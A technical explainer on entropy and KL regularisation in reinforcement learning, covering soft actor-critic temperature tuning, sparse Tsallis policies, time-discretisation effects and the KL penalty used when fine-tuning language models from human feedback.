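where ΔR is the difference in expected reward and ΔH the difference in expected future entropy, both discounted and calculated under the regularised optimal policy. An action that leads to N equally good options gains α log N, before discounting, over one that leads to a single option.

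A tie in reward does not guarantee a random choice. In *Decoupling Regularization from the Action Space*, Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024) consider an agent that can finish a task directly or move to a state with n ways of finishing, all for the same total reward. Without discounting, the optimal policy makes all n + 1 complete paths equally likely, so the agent finishes directly with probability 1/(n + 1). When n is 99, it moves to the other state with probability 99%.

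Future entropy can also reverse the order of two actions. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain of ten decisions. An agent can stop at the first step for a reward of 0.9, at the second for 0.8, and so on down to zero at the tenth. Continuing past the tenth step earns 0.5. Stopping at once is best, since continuing earns at most 0.8. With α at 1, however, continuing has a soft value of 2.74 because it leaves ten ways to finish, so the optimal regularised policy continues 86% of the time at the first step.

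Lowering the temperature restores the right order. Painter and colleagues prove that a planning algorithm based on soft values will find the action with the highest expected reward if

α ≤ Δ / (3H log |A|)

Here Δ is the smallest non-zero difference between the optimal values of two actions anywhere in the problem, H is the number of steps and |A| is the number of actions. In the chain, Δ is 0.1, so the condition requires a temperature below 0.005. This is very cautious, since the order becomes correct below about 0.14. But when Painter and colleagues raised the reward at the far end of the chain to 1, making it the best outcome, the algorithm often explored too little at low temperatures to find it.

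With continuous actions, entropy depends on how wide a range of actions is acceptable, so tasks that need precision are at a disadvantage. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this in a small example with α at 1. Half of the first actions lead to a "good" state, where the middle tenth of the action range gives a reward of 1 and the rest gives −20. The other half lead to a "bad" state, where every action gives −1. A skilled agent gets 2 more reward in the good state, but confining its actions to a tenth of the range lowers the entropy by log 10, or 2.3 nats, which more than cancels the advantage. After discounting, the good state has a soft value of −0.603 and the bad one −0.304.

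That difference is only 0.3 temperatures, so the exact Boltzmann policy would choose the bad state 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm with an entropy bonus. It did worse than the Boltzmann policy because its policy was a single bell-shaped distribution, which could not be split between the two halves and settled in the middle of the bad one. The example also works at any other temperature if the rewards are multiplied by that temperature.

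Zhang and colleagues prove, more generally, that adding suitable intermediate states to a problem can give the regularised optimal policy any distribution at a chosen state without changing the policy that maximises reward. Their experiments suggest that something similar happens in practice. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO, a common method they used as the comparison without maximum entropy, at steering a fast vehicle, flying a simulated quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At one critical moment in the vehicle task, the soft values were higher for steering further off the track, while values trained on reward alone were higher for the correction that PPO made. Performance in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks improved when the researchers switched to reward-only values wherever the two kinds differed greatly. Soft actor-critic did better than PPO in three other environments.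 In one of these, where the agent had to find its way around a wall, the same distortion helped it to leave a poor solution.

An entropy bonus can even make it worthwhile never to finish a task. Mohammadpour and colleagues tested soft Q-learning, with a temperature of 0.4, on an n-dimensional grid where the agent can move forwards or backwards along each dimension and receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal. An agent that chooses uniformly among the 2n moves collects an entropy bonus of 0.4 log(2n) per step, which is 0.99 in six dimensions and 1.06 in seven. Above six dimensions, the bonus therefore exceeds the step penalty, and they found that the time to reach the goal became very large.

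### Faster control shrinks the gap

The more often an agent chooses, the less each choice affects its total reward. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove this for systems that change smoothly. Holding an action for a short time δt changes both the reward and the state by amounts proportional to δt. If the value of a state varies smoothly, every action value differs from the state's value by at most an amount proportional to δt. As δt approaches zero, the action values in a state become equal and no longer contain information about which action is better.

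Suppose that steering the wrong way loses reward at a rate of 2 per second, and that the temperature α is 0.1. At ten decisions per second, the gap between the two action values is 0.2, or two temperatures, and the policy chooses correctly 88% of the time. At 100 decisions per second, the gap is 0.2 temperatures and the policy chooses correctly 55% of the time. The loss of reward rises from 0.24 to 0.90 per second, close to the 1.0 lost by choosing at random. The loss rises because the entropy bonus is available ten times as often, while the total reward at stake each second stays the same.

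Reducing the temperature in proportion to the time step restores the 88%. Dividing the differences between action values by δt has the same effect. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues note in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the gap between these rescaled values does not vanish as the step shrinks. *q-Learning in Continuous Time* (2022) builds a Boltzmann policy from a rescaled value of this kind, which does not depend on the time step, and proves that the new policy improves on the one the value came from.

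Rescaling keeps the action probabilities stable but doesn't keep the agent's movement random. Tallec and colleagues prove that as the time step shrinks, the path of an ε-greedy agent approaches a deterministic one, because its random choices average out. The same reasoning applies to a Boltzmann policy that draws a fresh action at every step. A robot that chooses between left and right 1,000 times a second can have a policy with nearly maximal entropy and still drive almost straight. Tallec and colleagues therefore explore with noise that persists from one step to the next.

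Small gaps are also hard to learn. A neural network with an error of 0.05 in its action values cannot reliably rank two actions that differ by 0.02. Tallec and colleagues compared DDPG, a standard method that learns ordinary action values, with a method that learns the rescaled differences. As the time step shrank, DDPG got worse at controlling two simulated walking robots and less consistent at swinging up a pendulum. The rescaled method was robust on the pendulum and on two of the three walking tasks. The exception was Half-Cheetah, a robot that can move in several distinct ways, such as on its head or its back, which may make the value jump between nearby states. There, even a very brief action can have a large effect, so the gap does not shrink with the time step.

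### Scaling the temperature to the number of actions

Mohammadpour and colleagues propose dividing the temperature by the largest entropy possible in each state. For n actions this is log n, so a nominal temperature τ becomes

α(s) = τ / log n

The maximum bonus is then τ in every state with a choice. In the example with n ways of finishing, the agent finishes directly with probability 1/3, however large n is. In the grid, the bonus can no longer outweigh the step penalty when τ is below 1.

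The rule also changes how the policy divides probability between a good action and many poor ones. If the best action's value exceeds that of each of N others by d, each alternative now has (N + 1)^(−d/τ) times the best action's probability. With 50,000 alternatives, the best action gets 99.6% of the probability at a gap of 1.5τ and only 0.4% at a gap of 0.5τ. With ten alternatives, the figures are 78% and 25%. When there are many actions, τ therefore marks the boundary between small and large gaps, so a designer can choose it without knowing the exact number of actions.

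In simulated robot tasks with a fixed temperature, the change did not reduce rewards and often raised them. Mohammadpour and colleagues also tested it on a drug design problem, where an agent builds a molecule from fragments. The number of possible additions varies between steps, and no single temperature can compensate for this. Dividing by log n gave a higher median reward than ordinary soft Q-learning, which tended to favour states with many possible additions.

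A drawback of the rule is that the odds between two actions depend on how many others are available. With τ at 1 and a gap of 1, the odds are 2 to 1 if there are no other actions. Adding 98 other actions, however bad, raises the odds to 100 to 1. This violates Luce's choice axiom, under which other options should not affect those odds. The rule also counts all actions equally, whether good, useless or copies of one another.

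A KL penalty towards the uniform policy removes the bonus that entropy regularisation gives for reaching states with many actions. Within a state, however, both methods give the same softmax policy for the same action values, so many poor actions can still have more total probability than one good action.

### Policies that drop poor actions entirely

Another response is to replace the entropy itself. Lee, Choi and Oh (2017), in *Sparse Markov Decision Processes with Causal Sparse Tsallis Entropy Regularization for Reinforcement Learning*, use a form of Tsallis entropy, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis. In each state, their agent receives a bonus of

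(α/2)(1 − Σₐ π(a|s)²)

With two actions, a gap d and a probability p for the better one, the part of the objective that depends on p is pd + αp(1 − p). Setting its derivative to zero gives

p = 1/2 + d/(2α)

The better action's probability reaches 1 when the gap d equals α and stays there for larger gaps, so both actions keep some probability only if the gap is below α. When the gap is α/2, the better action gets 75% of the probability, compared with 62% under the usual entropy bonus.

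The difference comes from how the two bonuses behave near certainty. As a policy starts to move away from always choosing the best action, ordinary entropy rises infinitely steeply, but the Tsallis bonus rises at a rate of only α. If the gap in action values is larger than α, that increase is too small to offset the value lost by sometimes choosing a worse action.

For any number of actions, the optimal probabilities are

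π(a|s) = max(Q(s, a)/α − c(s), 0)

where the threshold c(s) makes them add up to 1. For two surviving actions, the difference between their probabilities equals their gap divided by α, whereas the usual bonus gives this role to the difference between the logarithms. A large number of equally poor alternatives no longer overwhelms the best action. If 50,000 alternatives are all worse by 0.9α, the best action gets 90% of the probability, and at a gap of α it gets all of it. A softmax at the same temperature would give it about 0.005% in the first case and 0.005% in the second, to the nearest thousandth of a percentage point.

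Lee and colleagues prove that the Tsallis bonus reduces expected discounted reward by at most α/(2(1 − γ)), however many actions there are. The bound for ordinary entropy is α log |A|/(1 − γ). With 50,000 actions, γ at 0.9 and α at 1, the Tsallis bound is 5 and the entropy bound is 108. In their unicycle simulation, as they divided the range of movements more finely, the loss levelled off under the Tsallis bonus and grew roughly logarithmically under ordinary entropy. With 25 actions, raising α from 0.1 to 100 increased the share of actions that the Tsallis policy used from 24% to 99%.

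They also tried the policy for exploration in deep Q-learning, on two simulated control tasks with three runs for each combination of methods. On the easier task, balancing a pendulum, four of the five best combinations used it. On the harder task, moving an arm to a target, it did slightly better than ε-greedy exploration, and no combination with softmax exploration reached the top five.

A probability of exactly zero is risky while the agent is still learning. If it has underestimated a good action by more than the threshold allows, it stops trying that action and collects no new evidence about it. A softmax policy would eventually try the action again, but with a value gap of 15 times the temperature, this would take about three million choices on average.

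## How soft actor-critic sets its own temperature

Researchers designed soft actor-critic mainly for robots and other systems with continuous actions. Users of the first version had to choose a fixed temperature α for each task. In the second version, from December 2018, they instead choose how random the policy should be on average, and the algorithm adjusts α during training to reach that level.

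### The first version and its reward scales

With continuous actions, normalising a Boltzmann policy requires an integral over all possible actions, which is usually too hard to compute. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, therefore trained a separate neural network, the actor, to approximate the policy. For each state, the actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution. The agent draws an action from this distribution, and a squashing function maps each component into the range from −1 to 1.

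In the form that later became standard, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts and stores what happened in a replay buffer, a memory of past states, actions and rewards.
2. The critic moves its estimate of the soft action value Q(s, a) towards r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], where a′ is a fresh draw from the current policy.
3. The actor changes so as to reduce the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a).

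Reducing the average in step 3 brings the actor as close to the Boltzmann policy as a Gaussian can get, by the one-step result. In practice the algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because training the actor towards high estimated values would otherwise favour actions whose values are overestimated.

The first version of soft actor-critic kept α at 1 and multiplied the rewards by a constant, which has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by that constant. Haarnoja and colleagues used a reward scale of 5 for four simulated walking and running robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a simulated humanoid. These correspond to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. They also varied the scale on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. When the scale was too small, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the reward. When it was too large, the robot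 learned quickly at first, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and settled on a poor solution. They reported that the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning.

*Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) notes that the scale of the action values often changes a lot as the policy improves, so a fixed temperature that suits the start of training may be too high or too low later.

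### From a temperature to a target entropy

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced the entropy bonus with a constraint. The agent maximises its expected reward, but its average entropy must not fall below a chosen level H̄:

maximise E[Σₜ rₜ] subject to E[−log π(aₜ|sₜ)] ≥ H̄ at every step t

The expectation in the constraint is the policy's entropy averaged over the states the agent reaches at that step. Without the constraint, the best policy in a fully observed problem can be deterministic, so the researchers expected the average entropy to end up at the minimum the constraint allows.

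For a single decision, we can handle the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier α ≥ 0:

L(π, α) = E[r] + α(E[H(π)] − H̄)

With α fixed, αH̄ is a constant, so the policy that maximises L is the Boltzmann policy with temperature α. Let g(α) be this maximum value of L. Any policy that satisfies the constraint has L at least as large as its reward, so g(α) is never below the best reward attainable under the constraint. The tightest such bound is the minimum of g, which equals the best attainable reward because reward is linear in the action probabilities and entropy is concave. Minimising g is the dual problem, and the α that solves it is the temperature we want.

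The slope of g turns out to be simple. A small change in α also changes the best policy, but this has no first-order effect on L because the policy is already at its maximum. The slope is therefore the average entropy minus H̄, and gradient descent with step size λ gives

α ← α − λ(average entropy − H̄)

The temperature rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. For a task with many steps, Haarnoja and colleagues derive a separate temperature for each step by working backwards from the last, then simplify by using a single temperature throughout. In theory, the policy should reach its optimum before each change in the temperature, but their algorithm takes just one gradient step each for the critics, the actor and the temperature. The convergence guarantee for such shortcuts assumes a convex problem. Training neural networks is not convex, but Haarnoja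 and colleagues found that the method worked in practice.

### Two states that share one temperature

Haarnoja and colleagues chose to constrain only the policy's average entropy across states, rather than fix the entropy in every state. They wanted the policy to explore more where the best action is uncertain and stay more deterministic where good and bad actions clearly differ.

Suppose an agent visits two states equally often and has two actions in each. The two action values differ by 0.1 in the first state and by 2 in the second, and the target is an average entropy of 0.4 nats.

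| Temperature | Entropy at gap 0.1 | Entropy at gap 2 | Average | Next change in temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Up |
| 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.40 | None |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.53 | Down |

If α starts at 1, the average entropy exceeds the target by 0.13, so an update with a step size of 0.5 lowers α to 0.94. Further updates bring it to about 0.54. The agent then takes the better action 55% of the time in the first state and 98% of the time in the second.

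This meets the target with the least loss of reward. Under a Boltzmann policy, each small increase in entropy reduces reward by α times that increase. If we required 0.4 nats in each state separately, the agent would take the worse action 14% of the time in both. It would then lose reward at a rate of 0.05 per extra nat in the first state and 1.09 in the second, so it could lose less and still meet the target on average by being more random in the first state and less random in the second. The loss is smallest when α is 0.54 in both states. The average loss per decision is then 0.046, compared with 0.144 when each state has to meet the target.

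Multiplying all the rewards by ten makes the gaps 1 and 20. If the temperature stayed at 0.54, the average entropy would drop to 0.20, so the updates raise the temperature to 5.4. The ratio of each gap to the temperature is then the same as before, and so is the policy. This holds for any problem, because multiplying the rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy earns the most under a given entropy constraint. But the temperature takes time to adjust, so the early part of training can still differ.

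The drawback of this convenience is that the agent's randomness in one state depends on the other states in the average. If the agent spends 90% of its time in the state with a gap of 2, the temperature settles near 1, and the agent takes the worse action there 12% of the time instead of 2%. If both states have a gap of 2, the temperature rises to 1.09 and the agent takes the worse action 14% of the time. When no action values nearly tie, a fixed temperature leaves the policy almost deterministic, whereas a target entropy raises the temperature until some gaps are small relative to it.

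The average may include states that the current policy does not visit. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) points out that the code averages over samples from the replay buffer, which also holds states that earlier policies reached.

The published derivation is also missing a term, which You identified. The constraint contributes α(H − H̄) at each step, where H̄ is the target entropy, but the critic counts only αH. According to You, omitting the constant causes too much exploration when the target is positive and too little when it is negative. The supporting experiment is a pendulum task with one random seed. The argument seems too broad, because at a given temperature a constant added at every step should matter only when actions affect how long the task lasts. For example, with a target of −6, the full formula would add 6α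 for every further step, which would increase the incentive to keep a robot from falling if a fall ends the task.

### With continuous actions, a flat peak replaces the tie

When actions are continuous, the shape of the value function near its peak determines how random the policy is. Suppose that an action has one dimension and that, near the best action a*,

Q(a) ≈ Q(a*) − (k/2)(a − a*)²

The curvature k measures how quickly the value falls on either side. Substituting this into the Boltzmann formula gives

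π(a) ∝ exp(−k(a − a*)² / (2α))

which is a Gaussian with mean a* and variance α/k. If α is 0.1, a curvature of 10 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1,000 gives 0.01. The policy is therefore precise where precision matters and loose where it doesn't.

An action one standard deviation from the best has a value α/2 lower, whatever the curvature, and the policy also loses an average of α/2 in value per dimension. A flat peak therefore acts like a near-tie, because it contains a wide range of actions whose values differ by less than the temperature.

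The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has an entropy of log w, which is 0.69 for the full action range from −1 to 1, zero for a width of 1 and negative for anything narrower. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target entropy to −1 per action dimension, which gives −6 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six action dimensions. They list this value among their settings without deriving it, but scaling the target with the number of dimensions makes sense because the entropies of independent dimensions add up. An entropy of −1 in one dimension corresponds to a uniform choice over 18% of the range, or to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.089. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the same rule.

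With this target, the temperature in the two-state example settles at 0.79 if the curvature is 10 in one state and 1,000 in the other. The policy's standard deviations are then 0.28 and 0.028, and its entropies are 0.15 and −2.15, which average to the target of −1.

Automatic tuning removes the dependence on reward units, but the target still depends on the units of the actions. If the same actions were recorded on a scale from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, a target of −1 would still require a standard deviation of 0.089, which is ten times smaller relative to the range. Some recent methods specify the spread directly. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the entropy target with a target standard deviation, which is easier to interpret and more consistent across tasks. *SCQ* (2026) calculates its target from a standard deviation of 0.1,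 close to what the usual rule implies, though it uses a modified measure of entropy.

The Gaussian result assumes a single peak. If two separate ranges of actions are equally good, a single Gaussian can't match the Boltzmann policy, which uses both. In the example by Zhang and colleagues, soft actor-critic settled in the middle of the wrong region. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise, can represent several peaks, but their entropy is too hard to calculate. The 2026 paper on adjoint matching therefore updates the temperature using a lower bound on the entropy, so the true entropy reaches the target whenever the bound does.

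### What the benchmarks measured

Haarnoja and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots from a standard benchmark suite and on a humanoid with 21 action dimensions. They ran two versions of soft actor-critic, one that tuned its temperature automatically and one with a fixed temperature that they had tuned separately for each task. They compared both with DDPG, TD3 (an improved form of DDPG), PPO and soft Q-learning. They trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds and evaluated it every 1,000 steps.

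Soft actor-critic performed about as well as the other algorithms on the easier tasks and much better on the harder ones. DDPG made no progress on Ant or either humanoid task. Automatic tuning worked well on every task, which supports the main claim that designers no longer need to search for a temperature. The paper doesn't compare different target entropies, so it doesn't show that −1 per action dimension is the best choice.

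In the evaluation, soft actor-critic took the mean of its Gaussian at every step instead of sampling from it, and DDPG and PPO ran without exploration noise. Soft Q-learning kept its noise, which may have put it at a disadvantage. In the first soft actor-critic paper, the mean action generally earned a higher return on Ant than sampled actions did, as the average loss of α/2 per dimension would suggest. Soft actor-critic's benchmark scores therefore measure how well a deterministic agent performs after training with randomness. Haarnoja and colleagues caution that the mean may not be the action with the highest expected return, since training also rewarded entropy.

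The same paper compared soft actor-critic with a deterministic variant that had no entropy bonus. On the 21-dimensional humanoid, the deterministic variant's results varied much more between runs. The two performed about equally well on the other tasks, so randomness helped mainly on the hardest task.

The December paper also includes two experiments with real robots. Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, learned to walk on flat ground in about two hours, or 160,000 steps. It could then handle a slope, wooden blocks and stairs without further training. Haarnoja and colleagues attribute this to entropy maximisation, but they do not report training Minitaur without it, so the experiment does not rule out other explanations. A three-fingered hand learned to turn a valve in 20 hours from camera images, and in three hours when it received the valve's position directly. In an earlier study, PPO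 took 7.4 hours to learn the task without images.

### Targets that discrete policies cannot reach

With a finite set of actions, entropy cannot be negative, so the usual negative target makes no sense. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) instead sets the target at 98% of the maximum entropy. This is so high that, with nine actions, a policy that meets it in every state can give any one action at most 21% of the probability, compared with 11% for a uniform choice.

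Christodoulou trained the algorithm on 20 Atari video games for 100,000 steps each, without tuning its settings. It beat Rainbow, a carefully tuned version of deep Q-learning, in ten games, with a median difference of −1%, but in seven games it scored below an agent that acted at random.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, argue that in most environments no good policy can meet such a high target. The temperature then rises until the policy is close to random. In the game MsPacman, they scored 253 with the 98% target after a million steps, little better than the 235 that Christodoulou lists for random play. Christodoulou had scored 691 with the same target and a tenth of the steps, so other implementation details must also matter.

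A target can also be too low for the policy to reach. Xu and colleagues set the target for MsPacman to 1% of the maximum, or 0.022 nats, but the entropy levelled off near 0.1. They attribute this to some of the game's actions having almost the same effect. Since an entropy bonus splits exact ties evenly, a tie between two good actions in one state out of seven would be enough to keep the average near 0.1. Because the entropy stayed above the target, every update lowered the temperature, which fell exponentially towards zero.

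A temperature of zero correctly solves the constrained problem here, since the policy meets the minimum entropy without an entropy bonus. But the temperature may reach zero too early. The actor then learns to choose whichever action the half-trained critic rates highest, and its probabilities become so extreme that they are hard to change with further training. Xu and colleagues expect less trouble with continuous actions, because a Gaussian's mean can move even when its spread is small.

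To fix this, Xu and colleagues start with the maximum entropy as the target and multiply the target by 0.9 whenever the policy's entropy has settled close to it. Across 24 environments, with three runs each, this schedule had the best average score in eight. They say no fixed target came first in as many, but in their table a fixed target of half the maximum also comes first in eight. In MsPacman, the schedule scored 1,408 and the target that sent the temperature to zero scored 1,316, so the collapse did little harm there. In CrazyClimber, the schedule scored 4 and the 98% target scored 3,561. The results show that the best target varies greatly between games, but they don't show that the schedule reliably finds it.

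Sparse rewards can cause a similar collapse with continuous actions. *MINT* (2026) reports that the temperature settled between 0.06 and 0.10 on one task with rare rewards, where learning succeeded, but collapsed on another before the agent had found any reward. The experiment did not isolate the cause, but the theory suggests a likely one. Until the agent finds a reward, its soft action values contain only future entropy bonuses, which are proportional to the temperature α. Lowering α shrinks the gaps between action values by the same factor, so the Boltzmann policy stays just as random. If the policy's entropy is above the target, α therefore keeps falling.

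The temperature update responds only to entropy, not to whether the agent is making progress. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) proposes checking performance every 100 steps. If it has not improved, the algorithm pauses the automatic updates and uses a preset temperature for the actor.

### A minimum that works as a target

Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, argues that the algorithm is supposed to maximise entropy above a minimum, H̄, but in practice holds it at that minimum. The update lowers the temperature whenever entropy exceeds H̄, so it enforces an equality instead of a lower bound. In Kobayashi's experiments, the standard algorithm's average entropy stayed close to the usual target.

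The constrained problem should behave this way, because extra entropy normally reduces reward, and Haarnoja and colleagues had expected it to. Kobayashi's objection is therefore better understood as an argument for a different aim, in which extra randomness is worth having because it makes a robot more robust.

Kobayashi changes the target entropy to H̄ + Δ(s), where Δ(s) ≥ 0 is a slack variable that a neural network learns for each state. When the policy's entropy is far from this target, the network moves Δ towards the difference. When the entropy is close to the target, the network slowly reduces Δ, at a rate proportional to the temperature. This raises the target in states where the policy can be more random.

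Kobayashi tested three simulated robots in two physics simulators, with 24 training runs for each combination of task and method. After training, Kobayashi replaced 5% of the one-legged Hopper's actions and 20% of the other robots' actions with random ones. Policies trained with the slack variable had higher entropy, used smaller actions and generally earned more reward under these disturbances. Without disturbances they sometimes earned less, most clearly on HalfCheetah in one simulator. Lowering the minimum entropy from −1 to about −1.3 per dimension reduced this loss of reward.

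On a real robot arm, the policy adjusted the arm's stiffness and damping as it followed a moving target. When a person moved the arm by hand, which had not happened in training, the average return was 19.5 with the slack variable and 6.6 without it. The standard deviations were 51 and 72, so this is weak evidence that the slack variable helped. When the arm carried a half-kilogram weight, the returns were 20.3 and 12.3, but leaving the settings unchanged gave 23.0, higher than both.

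### An entropy budget for the whole trajectory

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, raise two further problems. First, the critic's estimates include α times the future entropy, so they become outdated whenever α changes. Second, the temperature update uses only the entropy at the current step, not how random the policy will be later. The December 2018 paper constrains only the average entropy across states, although Zhan, Wang and colleagues describe the standard method as imposing the same entropy on every state. A single temperature would in any case give different entropies to states with different gaps between action values.

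To deal with the outdated estimates, they train one critic for future reward and another for future entropy, neither of which includes α. The actor adds the two together using the latest temperature. For the second problem, they constrain the discounted sum of entropy over the whole trajectory to equal

ρH̄ / (1 − γ)

where ρ is a scaling factor. With ρ at 1, γ at 0.99 and a target of −6 per step, the budget is −600. A policy can meet it with an entropy of −6 at every step, or by being more random early on and more precise later.

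Zhan and colleagues added these changes to DSAC-T, a refined relative of soft actor-critic, and tested the result on eight simulated control tasks with five runs each. It had the highest average return on seven and tied for the highest on the eighth. On the humanoid, they also measured what each change contributed:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| DSAC-T with the usual target | 10,829 |
| Target 20 times lower | 11,455 |
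| Separate critics added | 11,786 |
| Trajectory budget added | 12,542 |

More than a third of the improvement came from lowering the target, which any version of the algorithm could do. The lower target is −20 nats per action dimension. A Gaussian away from the edges of the action range would need a standard deviation below a billionth to reach it, so this target requires an almost deterministic policy. Zhan and colleagues used it for the humanoid and one other robot that falls easily, and kept the usual value for the remaining six tasks. Choosing ρ for each task brings back some of the tuning that automatic temperatures were meant to remove.

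Their theoretical argument is also limited. They prove that a smaller entropy budget raises an upper bound on the return, which allows a higher return but does not guarantee one. When they increased ρ from 20 to 30, the humanoid's return fell to 11,747.

### Errors in the critic

Temperature tuning relies on estimated action values, so an error in the critic affects it just as a real gap would. If two actions are equally good but the critic overestimates one by 0.5, a policy with a temperature of 0.54 will choose that one 72% of the time. An error that affects both actions equally would cancel out, because the policy depends only on the difference between the estimated values.

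This suggests training the critic on the differences directly, as Tallec and colleagues did for fast control. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They kept the policy objective fixed and compared six alternative critics with the standard one on 14 tasks, varying the other settings at random. The study included about 27,000 training runs, counting those for competing algorithms.

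Learning soft advantages, which measure how far each action's soft value lies above or below the policy's average in that state, improved neither the return nor the robustness to other settings. On continuous tasks, Kleuker and colleagues got better results by replacing the standard critic, which learns from one step of reward at a time, with one that combines rewards over several steps from stored segments of experience. This version had the highest peak score on five of the seven continuous tasks. It also used larger batches of data and a different update schedule, so they attribute the gain to the whole combination. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, none of the alternatives clearly improved on the standard critic.

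## What a KL penalty to a reference language model preserves

A language model is a policy over tokens. Its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, its action is the next token, and each action leads to only one next state, the same text with that token added. Developers who train such a model with reinforcement learning usually want to keep most of what it has learned from text, so they penalise it for departing from a reference model instead of rewarding entropy. The Boltzmann formula then gives equally valuable answers the same relative odds they have under the reference model, which may be far from even.

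### From melodies to instructions

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied this penalty to neural networks that generate melodies and molecules. For the melodies, they trained a network to predict the next note in existing tunes. They then froze one copy as the reference and trained a second copy with rewards for following rules of music theory. The rules covered only part of what makes a tune pleasant, and the penalty kept the network close to what it had learned from data.

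Their comparison of methods shows what the penalty consists of. For any policy,

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σₐ π(a|s) log π_ref(a|s)

so the penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for choosing notes that are likely under the reference. In one variant, Jaques and colleagues kept only the second part. The optimal policy then always plays the single note with the highest total value, so they had to put randomness back afterwards by sampling from a softmax of the learned values. With both parts, the optimal policy is already random.

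Three years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty with human judgements. They worked with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in a version with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then maximised the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

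where x is the prompt and y the whole answer. The last term averages to β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues give the penalty three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In tasks where people judged only the style, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic.

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training:

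β ← β(1 + 0.1e), where e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

If the policy has moved too far from the reference, β rises by at most 2% per update. Soft actor-critic's temperature rule is similar, but it holds entropy near a target instead of divergence from a reference. Ziegler and colleagues set the target divergence at 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in continuations of 24 tokens. A policy that uses only some of the reference's answers, and keeps their relative probabilities, has a divergence of 10 nats if those answers made up about 1/22,000 of the reference's probability. For summaries, they used fixed coefficients of 0.03 and 0.1.

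*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were poor when the KL coefficient was 0 or 2, and best when it was about 0.01 to 0.02. At 0.02, a reward advantage of only 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵, or about 148, so small differences in reward matter a great deal at the coefficients with the best ratings.

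### The best distribution over whole answers

If we treat each complete answer as one action, the model makes a single decision, and the one-step result applies directly:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The log-odds between two answers equal their log-odds under the reference model plus their reward gap divided by β.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the Boltzmann formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. They use this to explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the texts with the highest reward, perhaps on a single text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

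One of their examples is a rule that a chatbot must never swear. Texts with swear words get a probability of zero, and all other texts keep their relative probabilities. A verifiable reward leads to the same kind of result as β approaches zero. If the reference answers correctly with probability p, the optimal policy does so with probability

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

which approaches 1 as β falls. The correct answers divide this probability among themselves just as they did under the reference, whatever the value of β. At exactly zero the guarantee disappears, because any distribution over correct answers is then optimal.

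The comparison with Bayes' rule is loose, because the data determine the strength of the evidence in ordinary inference, whereas here the designer sets it by choosing β. Halving β squares exp(r/β), which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view so far gives little help with choosing such settings.

They also credit the penalty with maintaining the original model's diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw a less favourable conclusion from the same formula. If two answers are both correct but the reference produces one 15 times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too, at every β. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change this ratio, and neither does better exploration. Their revised paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning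 for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), attributes the collapse to the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimises it.

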